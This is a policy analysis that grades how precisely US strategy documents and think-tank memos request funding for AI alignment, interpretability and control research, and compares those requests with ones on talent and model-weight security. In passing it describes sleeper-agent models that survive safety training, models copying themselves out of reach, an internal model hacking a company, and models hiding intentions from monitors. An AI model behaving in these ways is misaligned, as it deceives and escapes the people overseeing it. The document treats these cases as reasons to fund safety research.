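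Harris and colleagues organize their plan around two dangers, weaponization and loss of control. They define loss of control as the result of a failure to align artificial general intelligence, in which a system becomes so capable that it "escapes all human efforts to contain its impact". They use "catastrophic risks" to mean events up to and including human extinction. Like CNAS, they expect competition to leave safety work underfunded, and they warn that if technical safeguards keep falling behind, companies may be unable to handle the systems they have built.

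One of the plan's five lines of effort is therefore to increase national investment in safety research and standards. The first action listed under it in the executive summary is "directly funding advanced AI safety and security research including AGI-scalable alignment research". "AGI-scalable" presumably refers to methods that would still work on systems more capable than the people overseeing them. Developing such methods is harder than explaining a present-day classifier's outputs, and it is the problem that matters if the plan's claims about loss of control are correct.

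Harris and colleagues call on "the U.S. government" to fund a field but give no amount or date, so the request as worded in the summary scores 0. Summaries leave out detail, so the fairest comparison is with the summary's other proposals, several of which are more definite. Harris and colleagues propose a Frontier AI Systems Administration that could issue licenses, an observatory to follow developments in advanced AI, and an international agency to check compliance. Their example of a regulatory regime aims to ensure that anyone starting from nothing would need at least 18 months to train a model equal to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time.

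The plan starts with interim safeguards and export controls, which are meant to gain time to build regulatory oversight and government capacity. The delay is also largely meant to let alignment researchers develop better methods. If nobody does, regulators will face the same dangerous systems a few years later. A government that adopted the controls but skipped the research would accept the plan's political drawbacks and lose much of its benefit.

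### Preparedness without a research program

Two later reports mention loss of control or a similar risk, and recommend better information and faster decisions in response. The first, *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* by Egan, Michaels and Withers (CNAS, November 2025), lists "potential loss of control" with automated cyberattacks and biological threats as dangers that demand serious attention. It compares a major AI incident to the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, which it says held back nuclear energy for decades.

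Egan and colleagues want the government to build three capacities: awareness of what AI can do, the ability to change policy quickly, and readiness to respond to incidents. Their nine recommendations include legal protection for whistleblowers at AI companies, contingency plans, regular exercises with industry and a way of learning from incidents. None calls for alignment, interpretability or control research. The report explicitly calls for funding only once, to give CAISI enough to do its job, and has an appendix on the center's funding. It describes that job as technical expertise and evaluation, so the money should be classed as funding for testing.

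Because experts cannot say which of the bad scenarios will happen, Egan and colleagues put awareness and speed first rather than build policy on speculative fears. This uncertainty is a fair reason to hold back on regulation, which could impose large costs for nothing, but a weaker reason to hold back on research, which restricts nobody. Egan and colleagues themselves reject waiting for clear evidence of many risks, because "effective mitigations will take time to develop". Officials with a good contingency plan could have a misbehaving model switched off within hours, but they would have no method for correcting its objectives unless researchers had started work on one years before.

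The paper was meant to fill gaps in the Action Plan, which already included the DARPA program, so research may have seemed covered. The paper also notes that many of the Plan's initiatives needed dedicated resources, which could apply to the DARPA program as much as to any other.

CNAS had urged agencies to fund such research five months earlier, so the omission is not a sign that the think tank or these authors oppose it. That earlier submission to the White House, *Securing America's AI Future* (2025), calls the lack of interpretability a significant operational risk and an obstacle to public-sector adoption. Its request also scores 0, because it is addressed to "federal agencies" in general and names only fields. Withers, a co-author of the November report, later co-wrote *Off Target*. People's recommendations depend heavily on the subject they have been given, so the lack of a request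 in one report is poor evidence of its authors' views.

The June submission deals with uncertainty better than the November report does. CNAS argues that the government should fund research on the assumption that AI will keep improving fast, although it might not. Such research is most valuable in the scenarios where AI changes the most. If progress stalls, the government will have spent some money on problems that turned out to be less pressing, but if it continues, the results will be ready when agencies need them. The submission makes this case for research in general, but it fits loss of control particularly well, because that danger grows with capability.

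In May, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, published the second report, *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Mahmood, 2026). Mahmood rejects the "safetyism" and "doomerism" of earlier approaches, but he also writes that as companies and agencies give more important work to more capable AI agents, "the potential for large-scale malfunction grows" in ways that are hard to predict. He lists this among the basic facts that a strategy must account for.

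Mahmood proposes four pillars: awareness of AI within government, American leadership in developing and adopting it, denying it to adversaries, and preparing for threats it makes possible. None of them is devoted to AI malfunction. The fourth covers cyber crises, biological weapons and foreign governments' use of AI. The first comes closest, since it would assign agencies to test frontier models independently and bring more AI experts into government. Testers might well discover that a model malfunctions, but the strategy does not provide for finding the cause or developing a remedy.

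The strategy's list of subjects includes drones, energy permits and export controls, but not alignment research. It gives no sums and names no agencies for any subject, which is normal for a short outline, so alignment research differs from the others in being left out, not in being treated more vaguely.

Mahmood also warns that adversaries could probably sabotage American models by planting malicious behaviors that nobody detects. He proposes securing the supply chain, which would make sabotage harder but would not reveal whether it had already happened. To find a hidden behavior in a finished model, researchers need ways to examine its internals or draw the behavior out. They need much the same tools to find an objective that the model picked up by accident in training. *Off Target* (CNAS, 2026) notes that many detection and mitigation methods apply to both problems. A research program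 on planted behaviors would therefore fit an America First strategy without requiring anyone to accept the "doomer" view of AI. It would count as interpretability research if its researchers explained models, but not if they only tested them.

### Winning the race to AGI

The Special Competitive Studies Project is a nonprofit that continues the work of the 2021 commission. Its 2026 publications include reports on the army officer corps, public opinion and industrial robots. Its general advice on advanced AI is in *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a six-page January 2025 memo to the incoming president.

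The memo is about beating China to AGI. It proposes that the government fund several "moonshot" programs at once, modeled on the Manhattan Project. One would build a large computing cluster on a military base near Washington, under the president's AI adviser and with a general in command. A steering committee would start immediately and run for six months, and a national infrastructure bank would offer loans and loan guarantees for the long term. The cluster would earn three points on the specificity scale, for a responsible official, a dedicated program and a definite thing to build. The memo calls the moonshots affordable but doesn't estimate their cost.

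The Special Competitive Studies Project is concerned that rivals might turn AGI against the United States, steal it or use it to spread propaganda. It recommends that the National Security Council prepare options to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" hostile systems. Its nine defensive measures include export controls, cybersecurity standards and rules for protecting model weights, but none addresses an American system that behaves in ways its operators did not intend. The nearest thing to a request for alignment research is a line about international cooperation on AGI security, which includes "joint research". It does not qualify as one, because the research topic is unspecified and everything around the line concerns theft and misuse.

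The memo cites a Beijing institute dedicated to building "safe and controllable AGI systems" as evidence of China's ambition, but does not propose an American counterpart. It also praises AI Next, a $2 billion DARPA campaign announced in 2018 that included work on explainability, which it describes as a stepping stone toward AGI. The memo treats explainability as an ability that more advanced machines should have, and does not recommend using it to check whether they can be trusted.

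A program under pressure to beat China would have little reason to look for misalignment in the resupply agent, because the agent would appear obedient. The Special Competitive Studies Project could reply that the president needed a short list and that whoever built the cluster would work on reliability anyway. That is plausible for obvious faults, since a general would be unlikely to accept a system that ignored orders.

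### Warnings compared with requests

Only research-funding recommendations receive a score.

| Report | Danger from the AI's own behavior | Nearest request for money or action | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, 2021 | Unreliable systems that nobody will adopt | Research on interpretability and on controlling behavior | 0 and 1 |
| Harris and colleagues, 2024 (executive summary) | Loss of control, possibly human extinction | Alignment research that scales to AGI | 0 |
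| Special Competitive Studies Project, January 2025 | None | AGI moonshots | No request |
| Egan and colleagues, November 2025 | Loss of control, as one of several risks | Funding for CAISI | No request |
| Mahmood, May 2026 | Large-scale malfunction | Independent testing and more AI experts in government | No request |
| Atlantic Council, June 2026 (innovation chapter) | Safety failures that slow adoption | Research on evaluation and assurance | No request |

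Fear of losing control of AI does not seem to explain which reports ask for this research. The 2021 commission described ordinary engineering failures, yet it asked for the research twice. Egan and colleagues, writing when models could already work as agents, explicitly named loss of control but did not ask for the research. Only Gladstone's plan fits the pattern of graver warnings leading to requests, since it gives the gravest warning and makes the only request that mentions alignment by name.

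The length of the documents partly explains this. In 756 pages, a commission can recommend nearly everything its members consider worthwhile, and a sentence on interpretability doesn't force them to cut anything else. A six-page memo has to leave out most of what its writers favor. A request in the memo would therefore have been stronger evidence of priority than the same request in the commission's report, but its absence from the memo is weaker evidence of indifference than its absence from the report would be. The funding table is a better guide to the commission's priorities, because the members had to decide which items to include and how much money to recommend for each.

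## Policy papers written to ask for this research

The general reports gave this research a sentence or two among dozens of other subjects. A few papers make it their main subject, so they are a better test of how precise a request can be. The Federation of American Scientists published two of them, both written by fellows of the same six-month program on AI safety policy.

### Interpretability

The Federation of American Scientists memo on interpretability starts from the concern that AI may reach human-level abilities before researchers can reliably understand what happens inside a model. AI companies had projected that this understanding could take five to ten years, while some forecasters expected human-level systems as early as 2027. If both projections are right, officials will have to choose between deploying powerful systems that nobody understands and falling behind countries that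 deploy them anyway.

The memo's technical case is that knowing how a model stores facts and dangerous knowledge could help engineers make three existing kinds of repair more precise. They can edit a model to replace an outdated fact, such as which governments are allied. They can make it forget something it memorized in training, such as a secret blueprint. They can also try to block jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's safeguards. But editing and forgetting tend to damage the model's other abilities, and engineers discover jailbreaks only by trial and error. A defense agency would find more precise repairs useful whatever it thought of misalignment, which the memo mentions only in passing.

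The memo first recommends that Congress fund interpretability research through agencies including DARPA and NSF. The suggested instruments include grants, prizes, tax credits and two kinds of guaranteed demand. In an advance market commitment, the government promises to buy a product that doesn't exist yet if someone builds it to an agreed standard. As a buyer of first resort, it becomes the first customer for a new product. Both require the government to tell good interpretability tools from bad ones, and the field has no standard measure for that. The memo suggests that NIST could start developing one, but concedes that this may be premature. Grants are easier because reviewers can judge a proposal without a standard way to grade the result.

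Under the second recommendation, AI companies and interpretability organizations would sign research agreements with DARPA, NSF and CAISI. Red teams would look for weaknesses in systems meant for high-stakes work, and researchers would then study those weaknesses. If a red team found that one forged road report made the resupply agent recall every truck, interpretability researchers could trace the report's effect inside the model and look for a way to correct it. The agreements would combine a company's access to its own model with the government's knowledge of what an enemy might try.

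The third recommendation, a preference for interpretable systems in federal purchasing, belongs in the procurement record. Agencies would count not knowing how a system works as part of its cost, so a cheap but opaque system could lose to a more expensive one that is easier to interpret. This would require a ranking of systems by interpretability, which does not exist either. The memo expresses hope that the research will eventually make one possible.

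The funding request scores 2 on the specificity scale because it names agencies and instruments. The research agreements score 3 because repairing the weaknesses that red teams find is a concrete task. The main request of a memo devoted to interpretability therefore gets the same score as one line of the Action Plan. The memo gets no extra credit for its longer list of instruments, but it does leave out a sum, so a budget official who agreed with it still could not tell whether to ask for $10 million or $1 billion.

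### Assurance and security

The second memo is by Jam Kraprayoon of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and appeared six weeks before the Action Plan. Kraprayoon (2025), in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, proposes three areas of research:

- How AI systems learn and reason, and why larger ones develop abilities that nobody predicted, with evaluations as the main method of study.
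- How to protect model weights, computing hardware and supply chains from theft and sabotage.
- How AI agents learn over time, what they do when their goals are underspecified, and how to detect groups of agents that coordinate harmfully.

Only parts of the first and third areas count as alignment, interpretability or control research. An agency could adopt the whole program and still spend most of the money on tests and secure data centers.

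Kraprayoon is much more specific about how to spend the money, and proposes a research consortium of companies and universities led jointly by DARPA and NSF. Companies would contribute computing credits and access to their models. In return, government-funded researchers would work on the companies' deployment problems, and the companies would see the results early and keep the commercial rights. The government could use the results without limit for its own purposes. To avoid the usual contracting delays, the consortium would use "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from many federal procurement rules.

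NSF would also set up a fellowship with two tracks. Doctoral students and recent graduates would receive financial support, computing power and placements in government laboratories. Other researchers would serve fixed terms as managers who hand out small, quick grants. Kraprayoon estimates the cost at about $40 million a year, including the grants. He suggests NSF could start with a pilot of $5 million to $10 million under its existing powers.

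Agencies could also move 5 to 10 percent of their existing AI research funds into assurance and security without waiting for Congress. Based on the 2025 total of about $3.3 billion for non-defense AI research, that would be $165 million to $330 million a year. Researchers in other areas of AI would lose that money and would probably object.

The fellowship proposal scores 3 because it names an agency, a sum and an instrument. The consortium proposal scores 2 because the suggested reallocation covers the whole field and Kraprayoon doesn't say how much of it the consortium should get.

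Kraprayoon wanted the White House to include these priorities in the Action Plan. The Plan's DARPA program, which has NSF as a partner, resembles the consortium, but this doesn't prove influence, since anyone designing such a program would probably have thought of the same two agencies.

### A test for federal money

American companies invested an estimated $109.1 billion in AI in 2024, almost twelve times as much as Chinese companies, so an official might reasonably ask why the government should add any money. In its June 2025 submission to the White House, CNAS answers that federal money should go first to research that helps the government make or carry out policy, supports the foundations of the field, or lacks commercial incentives "for prioritization or publication".

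Arguments about underinvestment usually overlook publication. A company may do excellent interpretability research on its own models but keep the results secret because they would help its competitors. The government would then have a reason to fund similar research that is published, even if private spending were large.

Interpretability research could pass the test on all four grounds, but so could other subjects. The submission's other priorities include benchmarks, shared computing power for universities and the use of AI in biotechnology, and the summary gives no funding amount for any of them. The test can help an official decide whether a subject deserves federal money, but not how to divide a fixed budget among subjects that all qualify.

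### Trust as the limit on military use

In *Off Target* (March 2026), CNAS makes a more specifically military case, arguing that lack of ability has so far kept AI out of the most important national-security work. Models could not reliably analyze messy intelligence or conduct a cyber operation on their own, so agencies lost little by restricting them. Agencies gave analysis systems only part of the data, did not let planning systems carry out decisions, and kept cyber systems in closed environments under human supervision.

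The benefits lost to these restrictions grow as models improve. A system that analyzes intelligence well is more useful with access to more of it, and a good planning system is more useful when connected to command networks. At some point the only good reason to withhold access will be doubt about what the system would do with it. CNAS expects the advantage to go to whichever country can deploy systems it can rely on.

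Traditional testing is unlikely to provide that trust. In 1991, a timing error in the software of a Patriot missile battery let through an Iraqi Scud that killed 28 American soldiers. In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft. Accidents like these led to decades of investment in testing, which worked reasonably well because engineers could trace the rules in conventional software. They cannot do this with a neural network. CNAS cites an experiment in which Anthropic trained "sleeper agents", models that behaved normally until a particular trigger appeared. The models passed standard safety evaluations, and the hidden behavior remained after further safety training.

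Misalignment may also be more likely in war. Combat produces situations that were absent from a model's training, and the enemy will try to create more of them. Developers mostly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, while an army may need a model that keeps secrets, deceives an enemy or helps to use force, but only with authorization. According to CNAS, this is a meaningfully harder alignment problem. Companies with mostly civilian customers have little reason to solve it.

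The argument depends on officials holding back systems they don't trust. A commander can't make a system do a job it isn't capable of, but can give the job to a system that isn't trustworthy. Defense Secretary Hegseth's line about accepting "imperfect alignment" suggests that some leaders would do this, if he meant AI behavior. Misalignment would then cause accidents without slowing adoption. Research would be at least as valuable, but promising faster adoption would not persuade officials who were already adopting AI as fast as they could.

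CNAS considers misalignment most dangerous in models that can help build their successors and in models that can copy themselves to outside computers, beyond their operators' reach. It wrote that self-copying had not been a pressing concern as recently as 2025. In July 2026, an internal OpenAI model hacked the AI company Hugging Face (discussed in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Such an attack does not require self-copying, but both take considerable hacking skill.

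*Off Target* ends with eight recommendations for the government, mainly its national-security agencies:

- Build expertise in alignment, and add the subject to CAISI's areas of focus.
- Create test environments that realistically imitate national-security systems, possibly at the AI institutes in section 224 of the 2026 defense act.
- Run control tests that assume the model is misaligned.
- Fund foundational alignment research.
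- Promote methods that let developers prove how they trained a model without revealing trade secrets.
- Buy from a diverse set of developers.
- Use purchasing to support independent evaluators.
- Prepare to bring technical experts into government quickly.

Only the fourth counts as a research-funding recommendation. In it, CNAS advises federal research agencies such as NSF, DARPA and IARPA to "seek promising opportunities" in line with the Action Plan. The recommendation earns one point for naming agencies. The fifth also involves research and has a more definite goal, proving what went into a model's training, but it belongs with assurance because such proof doesn't explain or change the model's behavior.

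The low score is surprising because the paper describes several problems that could have been concrete research tasks. One is finding hidden behavior that survives safety training. Another is that training a model not to express bad intentions may only teach it to hide them. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors can sometimes catch bad intentions there. A request to fund work on either problem would have scored 2. The recommendation on research is three sentences long and doesn't include a specific problem, while the one on emergency staffing gives steps for clearing experts in advance and keeping them on standby.

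### A share of defense contracts

In December 2025, Judd Rosenblatt and Cameron Berg proposed funding alignment research through the Pentagon's purchases of AI in *Can the U.S. Trust AI With National Security?*, an opinion article first published in The Wall Street Journal. Both are executives at AE Studio, a software company that does alignment research, so they might benefit from the money. The Pentagon was negotiating contracts with AI companies worth up to $200 million each. Rosenblatt and Berg argue that major contracts of this kind should require companies to devote computing resources to four areas of alignment: interpretability, shutdown procedures that a model cannot get around, the removal of sleeper agents, and objectives that remain stable over long periods.

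Such a requirement might not need a new appropriation, and the research would take place inside companies that already have the models and the chips. But it would be easy to evade, because Rosenblatt and Berg don't say what share of its computing power a company should set aside, and a company could comply by relabeling work it had already planned. They also don't say whether the company would have to publish the results. A minimum share and a duty to report to DARPA would fix much of the problem.

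The set-aside scores 3 because it involves the Defense Department, contracts and concrete tasks. The article also proposes that the government create special zones for AI research on federal land and fund neglected alignment research directly through large programs. The funding proposal scores 1.

Rosenblatt and Berg argue that alignment research makes AI more capable, and that leading laboratories have adopted techniques first designed for alignment. If that were true of the whole field, companies would have a strong reason to pay for the research themselves, which weakens the case for public money. The case is stronger for the problems that Rosenblatt and Berg say have no commercial importance. Their comparison with China is also weak, because the $8.2 billion Chinese fund they cite is for investment in the AI industry, and they give no figure for Chinese spending on alignment.

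| Request | Agency | Sum | Instrument | Deadline | Concrete task | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federation of American Scientists: interpretability funding | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Federation of American Scientists: research agreements | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Kraprayoon: consortium | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Kraprayoon: fellowship | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| CNAS, June 2025: interpretability and robustness | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
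| CNAS, *Off Target*: foundational research | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rosenblatt and Berg: direct funding | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rosenblatt and Berg: contract set-aside | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

These papers set no deadline for the funding and give a sum only once, for a fellowship, which is fairly easy to price because it consists of stipends and small grants. The Action Plan's lack of sums is therefore normal even by the standards of the research's advocates.

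### Proposals from inside the AI companies

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement warning that AI development might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to control the pace of automated AI development. The number of signatories later reached 1,386.

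Developing the technical tools would take research, but the tools are meant to help slow AI down, for instance by checking whether other companies and countries have slowed down too. The statement doesn't mention alignment research or name a sum or agency, so it doesn't count as a request for alignment research. It leaves the subject out even though its signatories included experts in the field, such as Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. One OpenAI employee who signed wrote separately that alignment needed more resources because of recent events.

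The signatories want the option of gaining time. Like the delay in Gladstone's plan, the extra time helps only if someone uses it to make the systems safer. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, made a similar objection when he asked how stronger oversight, which the statement mentions as one use of the extra time, would solve the problem. The signatories may have assumed that their employers would do the research during a slowdown. A short statement that had to satisfy more than a thousand people also had little room for a research budget.

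Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the statement and went further in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and limits on the pace of the whole industry. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that government agencies or licensed outside organizations would test models for risks including loss of control, and that the government could block a model's training or release. None of the principles would have the government pay for alignment research, although Amodei writes that the danger of losing control depends partly on how well developers can look inside a model.

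*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists three bills that Amodei supports as ways to restrain China. Anthropic has asked for public investment before, according to The Decoder. Its Advanced AI Framework, addressed mainly to the federal government, combines obligations for developers with investments in society's ability to withstand biological and other threats.

Amodei's rules could still increase spending on alignment, because companies would have to pay for it. Parekh (2026) explains in *AI*, a newsletter post on the essay, that Amodei prefers to pace the industry by blocking models that reach certain capability levels without matching safety and security. A company that wanted to continue would have to improve its safeguards first. Anthropic has already done something similar voluntarily. Stanton reports that the company postponed training its next model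 from November to January, partly to improve the model's alignment.

Companies that do research to satisfy a regulator will tend to concentrate on whatever the regulator tests, and they may not publish their work. The regulator would also have to decide how much safety is enough for a given level of capability. If it relied on the companies' own research to decide this, they would be helping to set the standard they have to meet.

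## Comparison with recommendations on talent and weight security

None of the requests for alignment research described so far sets a deadline, and only one, for a fellowship, gives a sum. But the claim that such requests are rarer and vaguer than others requires a comparison. Recommendations on government AI staff and on protecting model weights are a fair one because they often appear in the same documents and compete for the same officials' attention.

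### Talent requests

Most recommendations on talent are meant to get AI experts into government faster. Some would create new hiring authorities, which are legal permissions to skip parts of the usual civil-service process. Others would speed up the security clearances that experts need to work on classified systems. Still others would keep outside experts on standby.

CNAS combines all of these in *Off Target*. It thinks agencies might suddenly need many more specialists but could waste money by hiring them too early. It recommends that agencies grant experts security clearances in advance and retain them through the government's existing contracts with AI developers.

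The Action Plan, in AGORA's copy, proposes an exchange program through which federal agencies could quickly lend AI specialists to one another. It also recommends that the Defense Department identify the skills its workforce needs and set up programs to develop them, and that agencies prioritize recruiting leading AI researchers. Much of the Plan's discussion of skills concerns electricians, students and workers who lose their jobs to AI. That material is left out of this comparison because it would not bring AI expertise into government.

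Congress has been more specific. Section 5301 of the 2026 defense act authorizes the Secretary of State to start a data and AI program at diplomatic posts, under the department's chief data and AI officer, according to a summary by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that runs the AGORA archive. The secretary must submit a plan within 180 days that covers hiring data and AI officers for the posts.

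### Security requests and RAND's five levels

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without its developer's restrictions or monitoring. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the nonprofit research organization RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that a thief with the weights could have run such a model for less than a cent per word. Recommendations on weight security typically call for standards for data centers, tests of a company's defenses, or research on tamper-resistant chips.

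RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and 14 senior staff at leading AI companies. They sorted attackers into five categories by resources and skill, and estimated which methods of attack each could carry out. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, puts the number of distinct methods at 38. RAND then defined a security level (SL) to match each category of attacker:

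| Level | Attacks that the defenses should probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Attempts by amateurs |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attempts by professionals |
| SL3 | Attacks by criminal syndicates or malicious insiders |
| SL4 | Most routine operations by the leading state hacking organizations |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable of those organizations |

For each level, RAND lists the security measures a company would need. Its report advises companies and leaves government action out of its scope, but the levels make requests to government much easier to write. An official who wants to protect the army's resupply agent can write that the Defense Department must hold its weights at SL4 by September 2028. That sentence would earn three points on the specificity scale, for an agency, a deadline and a concrete task, and the official could write it without knowing anything about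 network security. Nobody has published comparable levels for alignment, so an official who wanted the agent to be "aligned to level 4" would first have to define that level.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), developed with AI companies, government partners and security experts, turns RAND's highest security level into requirements. Its first edition concentrates on those that take years to prepare, such as constructing buildings and buying hardware. RAND has also applied the framework to a harder problem, protecting the know-how behind AI models, which a spy can pick up from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) describe five levels for this too, and conclude that the top two would require isolated facilities, intensive vetting and limits on travel.

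The levels are less exact than their numbering suggests. RAND describes its attacker categories as thresholds along a continuum. The SL5 standard describes its defenses only as ones that "could plausibly" stop the strongest attackers, and it states that its first edition omits many controls that SL5 requires. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave each organization to decide which secrets are worth the cost of protecting. An official can therefore use a level as a target, but the level itself doesn't justify choosing it over a cheaper one.

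### Scores for eleven documents

The table below covers five official documents and six general reports, all described above. They were picked by hand for prominence and relevance, so the proportions may not hold for strategy documents in general. The table leaves out defense bills that have not become law and the 2026 executive orders, which deal with cybersecurity, testing and terminology. The grades were assigned for this reference, and no second grader has checked them.

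The specificity scale needs a small adjustment for talent and security. A recommendation gets the instrument point if it specifies a means of getting the work done, such as a hiring authority, a contract condition or a dedicated program. It gets the concrete-task point if it specifies a definite action or product. A technical standard gets only the concrete-task point because it is the product itself.

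Where a document makes several requests on a subject, the table gives the highest score. A plus sign marks a minimum score, used when a request was graded from a summary or a budget line. A dash means the document was not graded on that subject, though it may still make such a request.

| Document | Research funding | Talent | Weight security |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Official documents** | | | |
| Action Plan, July 2025 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
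| Research priorities memo, September 2025 | 0 | – | – |
| Pentagon AI strategy, January 2026 | No request | – | – |
| NSPM-11, June 2026 | 0 | – | – |
| Defense authorization act for 2026 | No request | 4+ | 3+ |
| **General reports** | | | |
| National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, 2021 | 1 | 2+ | – |
| Harris and colleagues, 2024 (executive summary) | 0 | – | – |
| Special Competitive Studies Project, January 2025 | No request | – | 1+ |
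| Egan and colleagues, November 2025 | No request | – | – |
| Mahmood, May 2026 | No request | 0 | 0 |
| Atlantic Council, June 2026 (innovation chapter) | No request | – | – |

Five of the eleven documents include requests for research funding, but the requests are vague. Five of the seven requests score 0.

Because of the dashes, the table cannot show how many of the eleven documents ask for talent or weight security, but it does allow a comparison within the five graded on more than one subject. Four of those five ask for alignment research less precisely than for talent or security, or not at all. The Action Plan is a partial exception, since its research request scores the same as its security request and one point below its best talent request.

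The defense act has the widest gap. Its talent score comes from the program for diplomatic posts, for which the act names a department, a program, a deadline for the plan and the officers to hire. Its security score comes from section 1513, which, according to the advocacy group ARI, creates a framework of physical and cybersecurity requirements for AI that the Pentagon buys. The framework covers theft of and tampering with whole AI systems, rather than weights alone, and earns points for specifying an agency, a contract condition and a definite product.

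According to ETO's summary, Section 224 lets the Secretary of Defense set up research institutes for "foundational or cross-cutting" AI challenges. If Congress had added interpretability as an example, the section would have scored 2, for an agency and an instrument. That would have narrowed the gap with the act's scores on talent and security, though those would still have been higher. The secretary could still have declined to create the institutes, because the section does not require them.

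The 2021 commission's talent score comes from its funding table, which lists $21.5 million a year for responsible-AI officials and their staff. That item scores points because it specifies both an amount and the posts to be filled. The table has no line for interpretability research.

The table excludes the specialist memos. Kraprayoon, the Federation of American Scientists and the others wrote them to ask for this research, and their best requests score 3, as high as any talent request in the Action Plan. Including them would make research requests look more common and more precise than they are in general advice. A fair table of specialist work would also need papers devoted to talent or weight security, and RAND's paper, which sets a separate benchmark for each security level, is far more detailed than anything in the memos on alignment.

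### The Action Plan on research and on data centers

The Action Plan's research action, a program led by DARPA, scores 2 because it names an agency and an instrument. Under another heading, the plan recommends high-security data centers for the military and intelligence agencies. These centers must be "resistant to attacks by the most determined and capable nation-state actors". The first action under that heading is to create technical standards for the centers. The Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST would jointly lead this work, in collaboration with industry.

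The data center action also earns the point for naming an agency. It earns a second point for a concrete task, because an agency can finish and publish a set of standards. It includes no mechanism for getting the standards written and, like the research action, no funding amount or deadline, so both score 2.

A grader who also treated standards as an instrument would give the data center action a score of 3. That reading is reasonable, but it would count the same two words twice.

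Although the two actions tie, the outcome of the standards action is easier to check. An auditor could tell whether the standards exist and whether they address the strongest state hackers, the attackers RAND had in mind for SL5. The auditor could also confirm that DARPA had launched a research program, but could not tell from the Plan what the program should have found out. Responsibility for the research action is clearer, because DARPA alone leads it, whereas four bodies share the lead on the standards and each could wait for the others. The research action also commits an agency to spending money on a program, while agencies could write the standards without building any secure data centers.

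The Plan's other security actions are no more specific. The White House recommends that agencies adopt classified computing environments (score 0) and that several departments help AI developers protect their innovations from hackers and insiders (score 1).

Outside readers did not single out the research action as unusually vague. Breaking Defense's *How the Pentagon plays into Trump's sprawling artificial intelligence 'Action Plan'* counts about 19 actions that cite the Defense Department and calls the DARPA program "particularly interesting". It calls a different action "vague", a virtual proving ground for autonomous systems, because it was unclear whether the White House meant a physical site. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit with members from companies and civil society, found it unclear how agencies would carry out many of the recommendations. AEI, a conservative think tank, criticized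 the research action mainly for lacking ambition. Its commentary calls the Plan's steps on interpretability modest for the risks involved and says the partnership between DARPA, CAISI and NSF lacks urgency and scale.

### *Off Target* on research and on surge talent

The second comparison is between recommendations by the same authors. CNAS wrote *Off Target* to persuade national-security agencies to take alignment seriously, so it should be free of any general bias against the subject that might explain vague requests elsewhere.

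The recommendation on research scores 1, because CNAS names NSF, DARPA and IARPA but gives them only a field to fund.

CNAS addresses its talent recommendation to "the national security enterprise", which earns no points because it is not a named body. The recommendation also gives no sum or deadline. It scores 2 in total, for naming an instrument (the government's existing contracts with AI developers) and a concrete task (clearing experts in advance and keeping them on standby).

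The claim holds here by a single point. CNAS's research request is clearly directed at DARPA but does not specify what to fund. Its personnel request specifies what to do, but leaves unclear whether the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies or both should do it.

Another think tank, the Institute for Progress, follows a similar pattern in its broader submission to the Action Plan consultation. It asks for both interpretability and hardware security, and gives nearly the same reason for each. Companies are racing to build powerful models and find commercial uses for them, so they underinvest in making those models trustworthy and in defending them against state hackers.

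For interpretability, IFP proposes a "grand challenge" comparable in ambition to the Human Genome Project. Defense and intelligence officials would specify the kinds of interpretability they want, and the government would offer prizes for particular techniques, such as finding the circuits inside a model that produce a behavior. This proposal scores 2 because it includes an instrument and a concrete task but no specific agency. IFP says only that "defense agencies" could coordinate the work. For hardware security, IFP proposes that DARPA or the Microelectronics Commons, a Pentagon chip program, run a prize for tamper-resistant enclosures that do not slow the chips down much. This scores 3 because it also names who would run the prize. IFP clearly took interpretability seriously, and its interpretability proposal would also have scored 3 if it had named DARPA.

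### Submissions to the Action Plan consultation

The consultation itself is a much larger sample. NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research, published 10,068 responses after removing duplicates and confidential material. IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) describes a database built from these responses. About 93 percent of the responses came from individuals, mostly as short comments about AI and copyright, so IFP focused on 721 submissions from organizations. It used AI to extract 4,784 recommendations and tagged each with one or more of 20 topics.

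| Topic | Recommendations | Share of 4,784 |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 1,129 | 24% |
| Security | 721 | 15% |
| Talent and education | 662 | 14% |
| Evidence of risks | 605 | 13% |
| Government procurement | 476 | 10% |
| Basic science | 462 | 10% |
| Export controls | 194 | 4% |
| Open source | 156 | 3% |

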